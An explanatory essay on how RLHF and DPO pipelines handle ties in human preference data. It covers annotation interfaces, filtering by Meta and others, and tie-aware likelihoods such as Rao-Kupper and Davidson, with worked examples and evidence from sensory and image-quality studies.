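# Ties and indifference in reward modelling: what is lost when they are discarded

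## How reward models learn from comparisons, and where ties disappear

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward, which estimates how good people would find the answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other AI systems on qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

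The feedback usually comes as comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Quite often the honest judgment is that neither is better. A record of that judgment is called a tie, and a pair with a named winner is called a decisive pair. Indifference, the state of mind in which a person values both answers equally, is only one possible cause of a tie.

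Standard reward model training does not allow for ties. This section explains why by following a comparison from the judge's screen to the finished model.

### Collecting comparisons

The modern method goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without access to the true score in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to respond. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The team asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks.

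Language-model developers replaced the clips with written answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine answers give 36 pairs. At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn (Bai and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For the helpfulness data, the worker picked the more helpful reply and the conversation continued from it.

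Judges often disagree about which answer is better. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers about 63% of the time on a two-way choice, where random picks would agree 50% of the time. Because of this disagreement, researchers usually model the probability that a judge picks one answer over the other, rather than treating each verdict as a fact about the answers.

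### The Bradley-Terry model

Statisticians have had a tool for this since 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a hidden strength and derives the odds of each contest from the strengths, much as chess ratings do for players. It remains the most common basis for training reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In reward modelling the strength is the reward. Write Δ for the reward difference, the reward of the first answer minus the reward of the second, for the same prompt. Then

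P(first answer wins) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference Δ into a probability. A Δ of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual construction. The developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs one number, and scores both answers in a pair. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the log-loss

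loss = −log σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser).

Suppose the model gives answer A a reward of 1.4 and answer B a reward of 0.6. The difference, Δ, is 0.8, so the model predicts that A wins 69% of the time. If the judge picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the judge picks B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training pushes on Δ, and its size equals the probability the model gave to the other verdict. A verdict for A therefore pushes Δ up with a strength of 0.31, and a verdict for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.69. These pushes cancel when 69 judges in 100 choose A. If 80 in 100 chose A, Δ would settle at ln(80/20), about 1.39.

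When Δ is 0, a single verdict still pushes the two rewards apart with a force of 0.5, whichever answer won. This push shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. A decisive label on two equally good answers therefore teaches the model some difference between them, unless other labels push the other way.

Comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards in the example leaves Δ at 0.8, so every prediction and every loss stays the same. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of dreadful ones can therefore produce identical comparison data. Developers set the zero point by convention. OpenAI, for instance, shifted InstructGPT's rewards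 so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero. A tie doesn't determine the zero point either, but it does provide information about Δ.

### From reward to policy

The reward model is a means to an end. The end is a better policy, which is the field's word for the language model that writes the answers. Training the policy means raising its average reward while charging it for straying from a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before this stage:

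average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-reward answers. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For any two answers, the odds of writing the first rather than the second change by a factor of e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. If Δ is 0, the odds are the same as in the reference model. Small mistakes about near-equal answers can grow at this stage. If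 β is 0.1 and the reward model has wrongly put a gap of 0.2 between two equally good answers, the ideal policy favours one of them by an extra factor of about 7.4.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which combines the two steps into one. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The developer can then put the remaining expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Because DPO uses the same loss, it has the same problem with ties as the Bradley-Terry model.

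### Three places where a tie can vanish

A tie can be lost because the annotation interface has no button for it, a filter deletes the pair, or the loss function has no term for it.

Interfaces differ in whether they let judges record a tie. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that has no middle. On the eight-point scale, a judge who sees no difference still has to lean one way. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, describe this kind of forced choice as the norm in conventional preference datasets.

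Filters remove pairs after judges have labelled them. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their labellers to declare ties between outputs of similar quality, then dropped those ties before training the reward model. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the crowdworker had expressed more than the weakest preference available. On their eight-point scale, a worker who saw no difference would most naturally have clicked one of the two middle points, and the filter removed both. DPO pipelines, including Meta's for Llama 3, have used similar filters.

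The last obstacle to using ties is the loss function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities that the first answer wins and that the second wins add up to one, which leaves no probability for a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that DPO in its original form also needs a winner and a loser in every pair. This probably explains much of why ties disappear earlier in the process, since developers have little reason to collect or keep ties that their loss function cannot use.

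Whether a tie can be recovered depends on which of these steps removed it. A later project can restore a filtered pair if it was saved, but a forced choice is recorded like any other decisive preference. Liu and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's public data in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The winning reply asks what kind of running interests the user, and the losing reply asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average gap between the two replies' scores, across ten reward models from an earlier study, was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The crowdworker may have seen a difference that the ten models' scores don't capture, but the pair looks very much like a tie, and it passed a filter meant to remove weak preferences.

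### Four treatments of a tie

A developer who faces a pair of equally good answers has four main options.

Dropping a tied pair means leaving it out of training, so the model can learn how the two answers compare only from other pairs. *RENEW* (2026), which trains world models (networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions), drops tied pairs by default.

If a judge forced to choose between two equal answers picks at random, the label is a coin flip. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that a labeller who has to break a tie favours each answer with equal probability. Real judges may not be so even-handed, and any argument that forced choices are harmless relies heavily on an assumption of this kind.

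A half-win label records the tie as 0.5 for each answer, as a chess tournament gives half a point for a draw. The loss for the pair is the average of the losses for a win and a defeat, and it is lowest at Δ = 0. Christiano and colleagues already used this label for clips that a judge called equally good, but they left out clips that the judge could not compare. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) follows the same rule. Shortly before OpenAI dropped ties for InstructGPT, it used half-win labels in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) to train a reward model for a system that answers questions by browsing the web.

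The remaining option treats the tie as a third outcome. It replaces the Bradley-Terry model with a tie-aware likelihood, which gives probabilities for win, loss and tie. A tie parameter (ν) sets how often evenly matched answers tie. Chen and colleagues built two such likelihoods into DPO, taken from statistics papers of 1967 and 1970. *Reward Lightning* (2026) applies the idea to a reward model for generated video, on the ground that the ordinary loss often puts sizeable gaps between the scores of tied videos.

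The worked example shows how the treatments differ. Suppose that the pair with a current Δ of 0.8 is really a tie.

| Treatment | What enters the training data | Push on Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Nothing | None |
| Coin-flip labelling | A randomly chosen winner | Wider by 0.31 or narrower by 0.69 |
| Half-win label | 0.5 for each answer | Narrower by 0.19 |
| Third outcome | The verdict "tie" | Narrower, by an amount that depends on ν |

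The two possible pushes from a fair coin flip average 0.19, the same as the push from the half-win label. Over a very large dataset, the two treatments therefore have the same effect on the reward model. In a small dataset, where each pair gets a single verdict, the coin flips add noise.

Half-win labels and a third outcome for ties both pull a tied pair towards Δ = 0, but only the third outcome preserves the difference between indifference and disagreement among judges. Under half-win labels, ten judges who all declare a tie produce the same training signal as ten judges who split five against five. A tie-aware likelihood can distinguish the two cases because it assigns a probability to the tie itself, whereas a Bradley-Terry model with half-win labels predicts only wins and losses.

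### How common ties are

Ties are common enough for their loss to matter. The best public counts come from arenas, websites where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and then vote for one or declare a draw. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three open datasets of such votes: about 106,000 contests between text-only language models, 24,000 between search agents and 30,000 between models that also handle images. Draws made up roughly 30 to 40% of each dataset.

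Arena votes are an imperfect guide to training data. Arena voters are volunteers who ask whatever they like, and the answers they compare often come from rival systems, whereas a developer usually pays the judges and often draws both answers from one model. Two answers from one model may well be more alike than answers from two rivals, which would make ties more frequent. Instructions to judges could make ties more or less common. It is also unclear whether a draw in an arena means that the two models are equally good, and Tang and colleagues doubt it. Few datasets could settle the matter, largely because the usual ways of collecting preferences leave ties out. Liu and colleagues could not find suitable human-labelled data with ties, so they had language models label the ties instead.

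Researchers hold four main positions on how to handle ties. Some would drop them or force a choice, and spend the labelling budget on pairs with a clear winner. Others would give ties their own probability. A third group prefers graded preferences, which record how much better the winner is and can put a tie at the middle of the scale. Half-win labels are a crude version of this. The last group would replace comparisons with absolute ratings, where each answer is scored separately and a tie is two equal scores.

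They disagree on four questions. Does discarding ties bias the learned reward? Does a tie reveal something about the two answers, or mostly something about the judge and the question? Does training on ties improve reward models and policies? And does a reward model trained without ties still give equally good answers equal scores, or does it leave gaps between them that a policy can learn to exploit?

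## The case for dropping ties or forcing a choice

Dropping ties and forcing a choice both produce a dataset in which every pair has a winner. One argument for this is cost, since close pairs take many labels to settle. Another is that tie labels are hard to trust, because they may hide slight preferences and different judges use them for different reasons. Large AI developers have acted on this view, and researchers in older fields that depend on comparisons, such as food tasting and image compression, have tested parts of it.

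### How developers filter

Meta required annotators to choose between responses when it collected preference data for Llama 3, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. At each turn of a conversation, annotators picked the better of two responses and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. For both reward modelling and DPO, Meta used only pairs in the top two grades and discarded those with "similar responses". Annotators also improved some of the winning responses, by hand or by prompting the model to revise them, which gave those prompts a third response ranked above the other two.

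This filter removes stated preferences as well as ties. Meta discarded pairs in which the annotator marked one response as slightly better, along with pairs in which the choice was close to random. The only reason Meta gives for the cut-off is that the responses are similar, and it does not report how many pairs fell below it.

The developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 models avoided close pairs at an earlier stage. In a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, the developers describe drawing several responses from the current policy, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing only the most and least preferred for DPO. Chen and colleagues call this sort of selection wasteful because it discards judgments that cost a lot to collect. That criticism applies more to Meta than to Alibaba, since reward model scores cost little to produce. Chen and colleagues' own experiments also give some support to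 filtering out close pairs, because ordinary DPO did worse when they added tied pairs.

DPO itself may be part of the reason. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists as a key limitation that DPO ignores how much better one response is than the other. The loss treats a pair with a marginally better response the same way as a pair in which the rejected response is harmful or misleading. Some newer methods weight pairs by the size of the gap, and one trains on the easy pairs before the hard ones. A developer who sticks with the plain loss has a decent reason to keep only the pairs with a large gap.

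### The price of a close pair

Labels on close pairs are often wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the true Δ is 0.1, the better answer wins only 52.5% of the time, so nearly half of the labels are wrong. If the true Δ is 2, only 12% are wrong.

Research on image quality shows how many more judgments a close pair can need. Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, asked people to judge versions of ten photographs that the team had compressed or sharpened to different degrees. They calculated how many judgments a researcher would need for an 80% chance of confirming a difference between neighbouring compression levels. With forced choice, the median was 26 judgments for one pair of levels and 29 for the other, but one sailing scene needed 2,736. In such a case, they write, it is usually safe to assume that nobody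 will find the difference. A developer with a fixed budget could use that many judgments to settle about a hundred ordinary pairs instead.

Food companies use repeat-pair testing, in which each consumer makes the same comparison twice and the analyst removes those who contradict themselves. Market researchers writing in Quirk's, a trade magazine, applied this filter to a database of 119 tests and found 13 significant differences that simpler procedures would have missed. They often find that 60 to 80% of consumers cannot tell the products apart consistently, so the filter removes a lot of guesswork. It also identifies guesswork more directly than a tie button can, but every judge has to make each comparison twice.

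The cost argument, however, applies only to labels that a developer has not yet bought. Meta had already paid for the judgments it discarded, and Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object to the filter for this reason in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*.

It also assumes that a label's only purpose is to identify the better answer. A reward model also has to learn the size of the gap, and votes on close pairs measure this more precisely. After 100 votes, the standard error of the estimated Δ is 0.20 for an evenly matched pair and 0.31 for a pair with a true Δ of 2, because the vote split changes little between a large gap and a very large one. An even split over 100 votes shows that neither answer is much better, even though it doesn't reveal which is better.

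Researchers who want a fine ranking sometimes focus on the kind of pairs that Meta deleted. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of images that record the direction of light as well as its brightness, viewers first rated each image on a four-step scale, and equal ratings counted as ties. The team then collected side-by-side comparisons only for the pairs that the ratings had left ambiguous.

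### Slight preferences and private thresholds

Forcing a choice has a different rationale from dropping a tie. ASTM, a body that publishes industrial standards, allows consumer preference tests with or without a "no preference" option. Without the option, unsure tasters must pick a sample, and the hope is that their picks won't be entirely random. Suppose 60 of 100 tasters would say "no preference" if they could, but 36 of those 60 would choose sample A if they had to choose. The forced test would pick up this lean of 36 to 24, while the test with the option would record all 60 as having no preference.

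Gur, Rubin and colleagues (1997), in *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality*, had three radiologists judge 140 pairs of chest images, each with an original and a compressed copy. When the radiologists had to choose, they picked the original 66.8% of the time. A five-category scale was worse at detecting the same small differences.

Mantiuk and colleagues also favoured forced choice. They compared it with two methods in which people rated images on a five-point scale, and with one in which people marked on a sliding scale how much better one image was and could leave the slider at zero if the two looked the same. They measured each method's sensitivity by the effect size, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Forced choice had a significantly larger effect size than either rating method. It was also the fastest method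 for comparing two versions of a scene. In half an hour, an observer could complete 170 measurements by forced choice, 130 with the slider, and 65 or 40 with the rating methods.

For the question of ties, though, the relevant comparison is between the slider and forced choice, and their effect sizes did not differ significantly. Raters using the slider also have to judge how far apart the options are, so any shortfall could come from that extra work. The experiment shows that a simple question can beat a complicated one, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a simple question should include a tie option.

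The other complaint about tie buttons is that judges differ in how readily they use them. Suppose two judges both sense that answer A is slightly better. One presses the tie button whenever she has any doubt, so she records a tie. The other presses it only when he sees no difference at all, so he records a win for A. If they had to choose, both would pick A, and their different habits would not affect the data.

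Tasting tests show that these habits can be strong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, gave consumers pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies. Some pairs were placebos, with two samples as close to identical as the researchers could make them. Most consumers still reported a preference between them. The test format may encourage this, since a person who has to say which of two juices is nicer will naturally assume that one of them is. Asking people how much they liked each sample produced only slightly fewer false preferences.

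Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, describe it as well established that a sizeable share of people will state a preference between identical samples, and note that the share can depend on the type of product. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, attribute some of these preferences to consumers who avoid the "no preference" option out of habit, and suggest using placebo pairs to identify and remove those consumers. Language model developers would find this hard to copy, because annotators would notice immediately that two texts were identical, and it is difficult to produce different texts of certifiably equal quality.

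If people avoid the tie button even when the samples are identical, recorded ties are a poor measure of indifference, as critics of tie buttons claim. But the same experiments also weaken the case for forced choice, because many stated preferences are false and removing the button can only add more.

Forced choice may still work for large groups, because individual errors can cancel out. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, gave 90 consumers two similar kinds of chips and two similar fruit drinks, one with 8% sugar and one with 7%. They used three test formats, and in each, fewer than 30% of consumers chose "no preference". Individuals often contradicted themselves from one format to the next, but the group favoured the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time.

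### A direct test of the "not sure" button

The best evidence on offering a "not sure" option comes from an experiment that changed little else. Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, recruited 254 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site and showed them pairs of images filled with black dots. One image had 300 dots and the other between 302 and 340, and the worker had to say which had more. Comparing dots is not the same as judging quality, but it has a right answer. Each worker judged 40 pairs by forced choice and 40 with "not sure" as a third option, with the two formats in random order. The team excluded 19 workers who failed attention checks or skipped too many questions.

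The remaining workers answered "not sure" for 10% of the pairs. Adding up the published counts allows a comparison of three ways to handle doubt:

| Treatment | Labels kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 9,332 | 71.7% |
| Button offered, "not sure" dropped | 8,401 | 72.5% |
| Button offered, "not sure" split evenly | 9,332 | 70.3% |

Dropping the doubtful answers gave the cleanest labels, though by less than one percentage point. Forced choice gave the largest number of correct ones.

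Without the button, workers gave 603 more correct answers and 328 more wrong ones. If removing it changed nothing else, people who would have pressed it guessed right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The estimate is rough, and anything from just over half to about three quarters would fit the data. Still, defenders of forced choice would predict this result. It also raises doubts about Meta's filter, which collects forced choices and then deletes the weak ones.

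Jenadeleh and colleagues nevertheless recommend the "not sure" button. They fitted a curve relating the number of extra dots to the share of correct answers, counting each "not sure" as half right and half wrong. The curve fitted the data collected with the button well, but a standard test rejected its fit to the forced choices. The order of difficulty also came out better with the button, with a rank correlation of 0.87 against 0.83, although the margins of error overlap. Forced guesses seem to have raised average accuracy but spread it less evenly across the levels of difficulty.

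These results are a fair answer to the worry about private thresholds. If differences in how people use the button added serious noise, the format with the button should have fitted worse, but it fitted better. The results may not carry over to chatbot answers, where judges can differ both on what counts as good and on when to admit doubt.

Engineers had earlier justified the button by saying it made the task easier for judges, but offered no evidence. Jenadeleh and colleagues found a small effect. The median rating for mental demand was 75 out of 100 with the button and 77.5 without it, and overall workload did not differ significantly. But each of these judgments took a few seconds, and choosing between two long answers on a delicate subject could be harder. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), 18 of 20 participants who talked through three forced comparisons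 showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs of it in two or more comparisons.

*Internal Pluralism* also objects that a forced choice gives a decision made in conflict or indifference the same authority as one that a person fully endorses, and accuracy figures cannot answer that objection. Giving both the same authority hardly matters when people are judging dots, because the right answer does not depend on what anyone endorses. But a reward model is supposed to learn what people value, and if a person values two answers equally, there is no hidden right answer for a guess to reveal.

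### What dropping has to assume

Dropping a tied pair loses nothing if the remaining pairs provide the same information. This is most plausible when every item appears in many comparisons. If two photographs tie but each has also been compared with a dozen others, those results will place them close together anyway. There is also a proof that dropping ties can be harmless under certain conditions.

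Reward modelling data often lacks overlapping comparisons, in which the same answer is compared with several others. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT did rank at least four answers to each prompt, so an answer that tied with one usually still had decisive comparisons with others. But Meta's annotators normally compared only two, so when Meta discarded a tied pair, it removed both answers from the preference data. The reward model could then learn how they compared only by generalising from other prompts.

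Whether a reward model trained without ties generalises correctly depends on what the ties had in common. Suppose judges declare a tie whenever two answers differ only in formatting, such as when one uses bullet points. Suppose also that in the decisive pairs, the better answer happens to use bullet points more often. The ties are the only direct evidence that bullet points add nothing. If the developer drops them, a reward for good content and a reward for bullet points fit the remaining pairs equally well.

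Forcing a choice keeps those pairs, but this is harmless only if judges who see no difference choose at random. If they tend to pick the answer with bullet points, the model will learn from these pairs to reward bullet points, when it should have learned not to.

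## The case for giving ties their own probability

Since about 1960, statisticians have been able to keep ties by treating a tie as a third verdict with its own probability. Rao and Kupper, who developed one of the standard models in 1967, argued in a passage that Chen and colleagues quote that a model that doesn't allow ties wastes some of the information judges give when they state no preference.

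These tie-aware likelihoods rest on different accounts of why judges declare ties, and they disagree about how often clearly unequal answers should tie.

### A threshold for noticing a difference

The oldest approach builds on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 account of comparison. In this account, a judge's impression of each item varies from one occasion to the next, and the difference between two impressions follows a normal distribution around the true difference, Δ. The judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, points out that banning ties in this model means assuming that judges can perceive every difference, however small.

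The thesis assumes instead that a judge declares a tie whenever the difference between the two impressions lies between −t and t. If Δ is measured in standard deviations of that difference, then

P(first wins) = Φ(Δ − t) and P(second wins) = Φ(−Δ − t),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Ties take up the remaining probability. When t is 0.67, equal items tie half the time. Glenn and David published this model in 1960.

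Rao and Kupper kept the threshold but replaced the normal distribution with the logistic one, which makes their model an extension of Bradley-Terry. Suppose the judge senses Δ plus a random error Z, where Z follows a logistic distribution. The judge names the first answer only if Δ + Z exceeds a threshold α, and names the second only if Δ + Z is below −α. Because the logistic distribution is symmetric around zero,

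P(first wins) = P(Z > α − Δ) = σ(Δ − α)

P(second wins) = P(Z < −α − Δ) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(Δ − α) − σ(−Δ − α).

With the tie parameter ν = e^α, the same probabilities become

P(first wins) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + ν)

P(second wins) = 1 / (1 + νe^Δ)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)e^Δ / [(e^Δ + ν)(1 + νe^Δ)].

If α is 0, then ν is 1, ties have zero probability, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equal answers tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so they tie half the time when ν is 3.

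Rao and Kupper had the limits of perception in mind, and later users have kept that reading. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) describes the threshold as a judge's inability to tell two items apart. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) applies the model to judges who compared the rates of honour-based abuse in pairs of local wards and sometimes could not say which was higher. Each ward has a true rate that the judges may not know, whereas a person comparing two chatbot answers may notice every difference between them and still value them equally. The formula can describe both situations because it requires only that ties become more likely as Δ approaches zero, so a good fit doesn't show which one produced the ties.

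The threshold can also answer the complaint that judges use the tie button differently. The more readily a judge declares a tie, the larger that judge's α. If each judge labels enough pairs, a developer can estimate a separate α for each judge and still learn a single Δ per pair.

### Keeping the odds of a win

Davidson's 1970 model starts from a property of Bradley-Terry that Rao and Kupper gave up. In Bradley-Terry, the odds that the first answer wins rather than loses are e^Δ. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) notes that, as a result, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1.

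The Rao-Kupper model breaks the rule that the odds of a win over a loss multiply across steps. With ν = 3 and three answers spaced one unit of reward apart, those odds are 4.35 at each step. Multiplying them gives 18.9, but the model's odds for the top answer against the bottom one are 16.5.

Davidson required the odds to stay at e^Δ and added a rule for ties, that their probability should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it shrinks when either answer becomes unlikely to win. These two requirements determine the whole model:

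1. Call the probability of a loss L. The odds rule makes the probability of a win e^Δ × L.
2. The geometric mean of the two is √(e^Δ × L × L), or e^(Δ/2) × L. Writing the constant of proportionality as 2ν gives a tie probability of 2νe^(Δ/2) × L.
3. The three probabilities must add up to one, so L = 1 / (1 + e^Δ + 2νe^(Δ/2)).

The result is

P(first wins) = e^Δ / (1 + e^Δ + 2νe^(Δ/2))

P(tie) = 2νe^(Δ/2) / (1 + e^Δ + 2νe^(Δ/2)).

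Equal answers tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), which is one half when ν is 1. Chen and colleagues write the constant as 2ν, but other researchers use a single symbol for it. The tie parameter in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019), which extends the model to choices among several items, is therefore twice as large as ν for the same data. Anyone using a published value has to check which convention it follows.

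When ν is 1, the denominator becomes (1 + e^(Δ/2))², and the probabilities are those of a judge who makes two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, each with half the reward difference, and declares a tie if they disagree.

Because Davidson's model keeps the odds at e^Δ, the decisive pairs on their own follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same Δ. This isn't true of Rao-Kupper, so the choice between the two models affects whether dropping ties biases the learned reward.

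### The two models compared

The table gives each model's predictions when equal answers tie half the time, which means ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. Some rows do not add to 100% because of rounding.

| Δ | Model | Win | Tie | Loss | Odds of win to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rao-Kupper | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 1.0 |
| 0 | Davidson | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 1.0 |
| 1 | Rao-Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 4.4 |
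| 1 | Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 2.7 |
| 3 | Rao-Kupper | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 53.3 |
| 3 | Davidson | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% | 20.1 |

The two models give the same tie probability when answers are equally good, but diverge as the reward gap Δ grows. At a Δ of 3, Davidson predicts more than twice as many ties as Rao-Kupper. For large gaps, each extra unit of Δ cuts the tie probability by about 63% under Rao-Kupper but only about 39% under Davidson. Because the same Δ corresponds to different tie probabilities, a developer who switches models may need to retune β, which sets the penalty for straying from the reference model.

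The models also differ in how strongly a single verdict moves the reward. In the earlier worked example, the pair had a current Δ of 0.8. With the values of ν from the table, a tie narrows that gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.30 under Rao-Kupper and 0.10 under Davidson, compared with 0.19 for the half-win label. Davidson's gradient approaches 0.19 as ν shrinks towards zero.

A win for the first answer also widens the gap more under the tie-aware models, with a force of 0.57 under Rao-Kupper and 0.40 under Davidson, compared with 0.31 under Bradley-Terry. If a model gives ties a high probability, a win is stronger evidence that one answer is clearly better. A tie-aware likelihood therefore changes what the model learns from every decisive pair, even if the dataset contains few ties.

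### Estimating the tie parameter

If a developer knew that two answers were equal, the share of judges who called them a tie would give ν directly. Nobody knows this in advance, and the overall share of ties in a dataset understates how often equal answers tie, because many of the pairs are unequal. Developers usually estimate ν and the rewards together, choosing the values that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Under Davidson's model, these values make the expected number of ties equal the number observed.

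In a dataset from the 1950s, thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, and chose "no preference" in 43 of the 300 judgments. All three classic papers on ties used the results. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted models to the full data, which also record the strength of each preference. With three outcomes, Agresti's logistic model is the same as Rao-Kupper and the normal version is the same as Glenn-David.

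The logistic fit put the threshold α at 0.37, so ν is about 1.45 and equal ribbons would tie about 18% of the time. The normal version gives 17%. Both fitted the data well, so the choice of distribution made little difference here. Agresti warns that the usual margins of error may be wrong when the same people judge every pair, since one person's verdicts may be related to each other. The same problem applies when a small team of annotators labels thousands of answers.

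Researchers who train language models with these likelihoods have usually set ν by hand. Chen and colleagues assumed that equal answers tie half the time, so they used ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. They used the same values for translation data, where half the pairs were ties, and summarisation data, where about 15% were. Liu and colleagues tried 2, 5 and 10 in the Rao-Kupper model and kept 5, which had given the best accuracy in an earlier test on data without ties. With ν = 5, equal answers tie 67% of the time, yet the two language models that labelled ties for them found only 847 and 3,553 in more than 160,000 pairs. If the typical Δ were 1, a ν of about 1.06 would account for even the larger count.

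A poor choice of ν distorts the rewards. Suppose judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with a ν of 1.45, as the secretaries did, and the true Δ of a pair is 1. They will choose the better answer 65% of the time, declare a tie 15% of the time and choose the worse answer 20% of the time. A developer who fixes ν at 3 and fits Δ to these verdicts will get 1.48, because a ν of 3 makes ties common between close answers, and only a wider gap can bring the predicted share of ties nearer to 15%. The fitted model still predicts ties 34% of the time.

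The inflation is proportionally largest for close pairs. In the same example, a very small gap grows by 63%, while a gap of 3 grows by 23%. If every gap grew by the same percentage, a developer could correct the inflation by raising β, but no single β can correct growth that varies with the gap. Setting ν too low has the opposite effect. If the true ν is 3 and the developer uses 1.45, a Δ of 1 shrinks to 0.64. Davidson's model has the same weakness. If equally good responses actually tie 18% of the time and the developer assumes 50%, a Δ of 1 becomes 1.63.

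*Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) estimates the threshold from the outcomes as a whole before estimating the competitors' strengths, and in tournaments without ties the estimate is zero. Zero is correct for a sport that has no draws. But if preference data was collected by forced choice, a developer cannot tell from the labels how often judges would have declared a tie, and has to get ν from another source.

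A large neural network raises a different problem, because it can memorise its training pairs. It can give every tied pair a Δ of 0 and every decisive pair an enormous Δ, and the training data then become more probable as ν rises. Estimating ν on pairs the network has not seen avoids this. Tang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they predicted arena votes. They used the first 5% of each dataset to choose a draw margin, the range within which a contest counts as too close to call, and tested their predictions on the rest.

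### Draws in games and sport

TrueSkill, a rating system that Herbrich and colleagues introduced in 2006 for matching players on Xbox Live, includes a draw margin. It represents each player's skill with a normal distribution, which is wide for a newcomer and narrow for a regular. In each game, both players perform somewhat above or below their skill. A player wins by outperforming the opponent by more than the margin ε, and a smaller difference is a draw.

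TrueSkill uses Glenn and David's threshold, ε, but also accounts for uncertainty about the players' skills. Two players with equal average ratings draw with probability 2Φ(ε/s) − 1, where s combines the randomness of play with the uncertainty about both skills. The chance of a draw is 68% if s equals ε and 38% if s is twice ε. TrueSkill therefore predicts fewer draws between two newcomers than between two regulars with the same ratings, because the newcomers' actual skills may well differ more than their ratings do.

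Other researchers have derived ties without a threshold. Baker and Scarf (2020) gave competitors' performances discrete distributions, chiefly the geometric distribution, so that two performances can be exactly equal. Hankin (2020) treated the draw as a third competitor in every game. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, reviews both and says that models with ties are still rarely used because they fit real results poorly.

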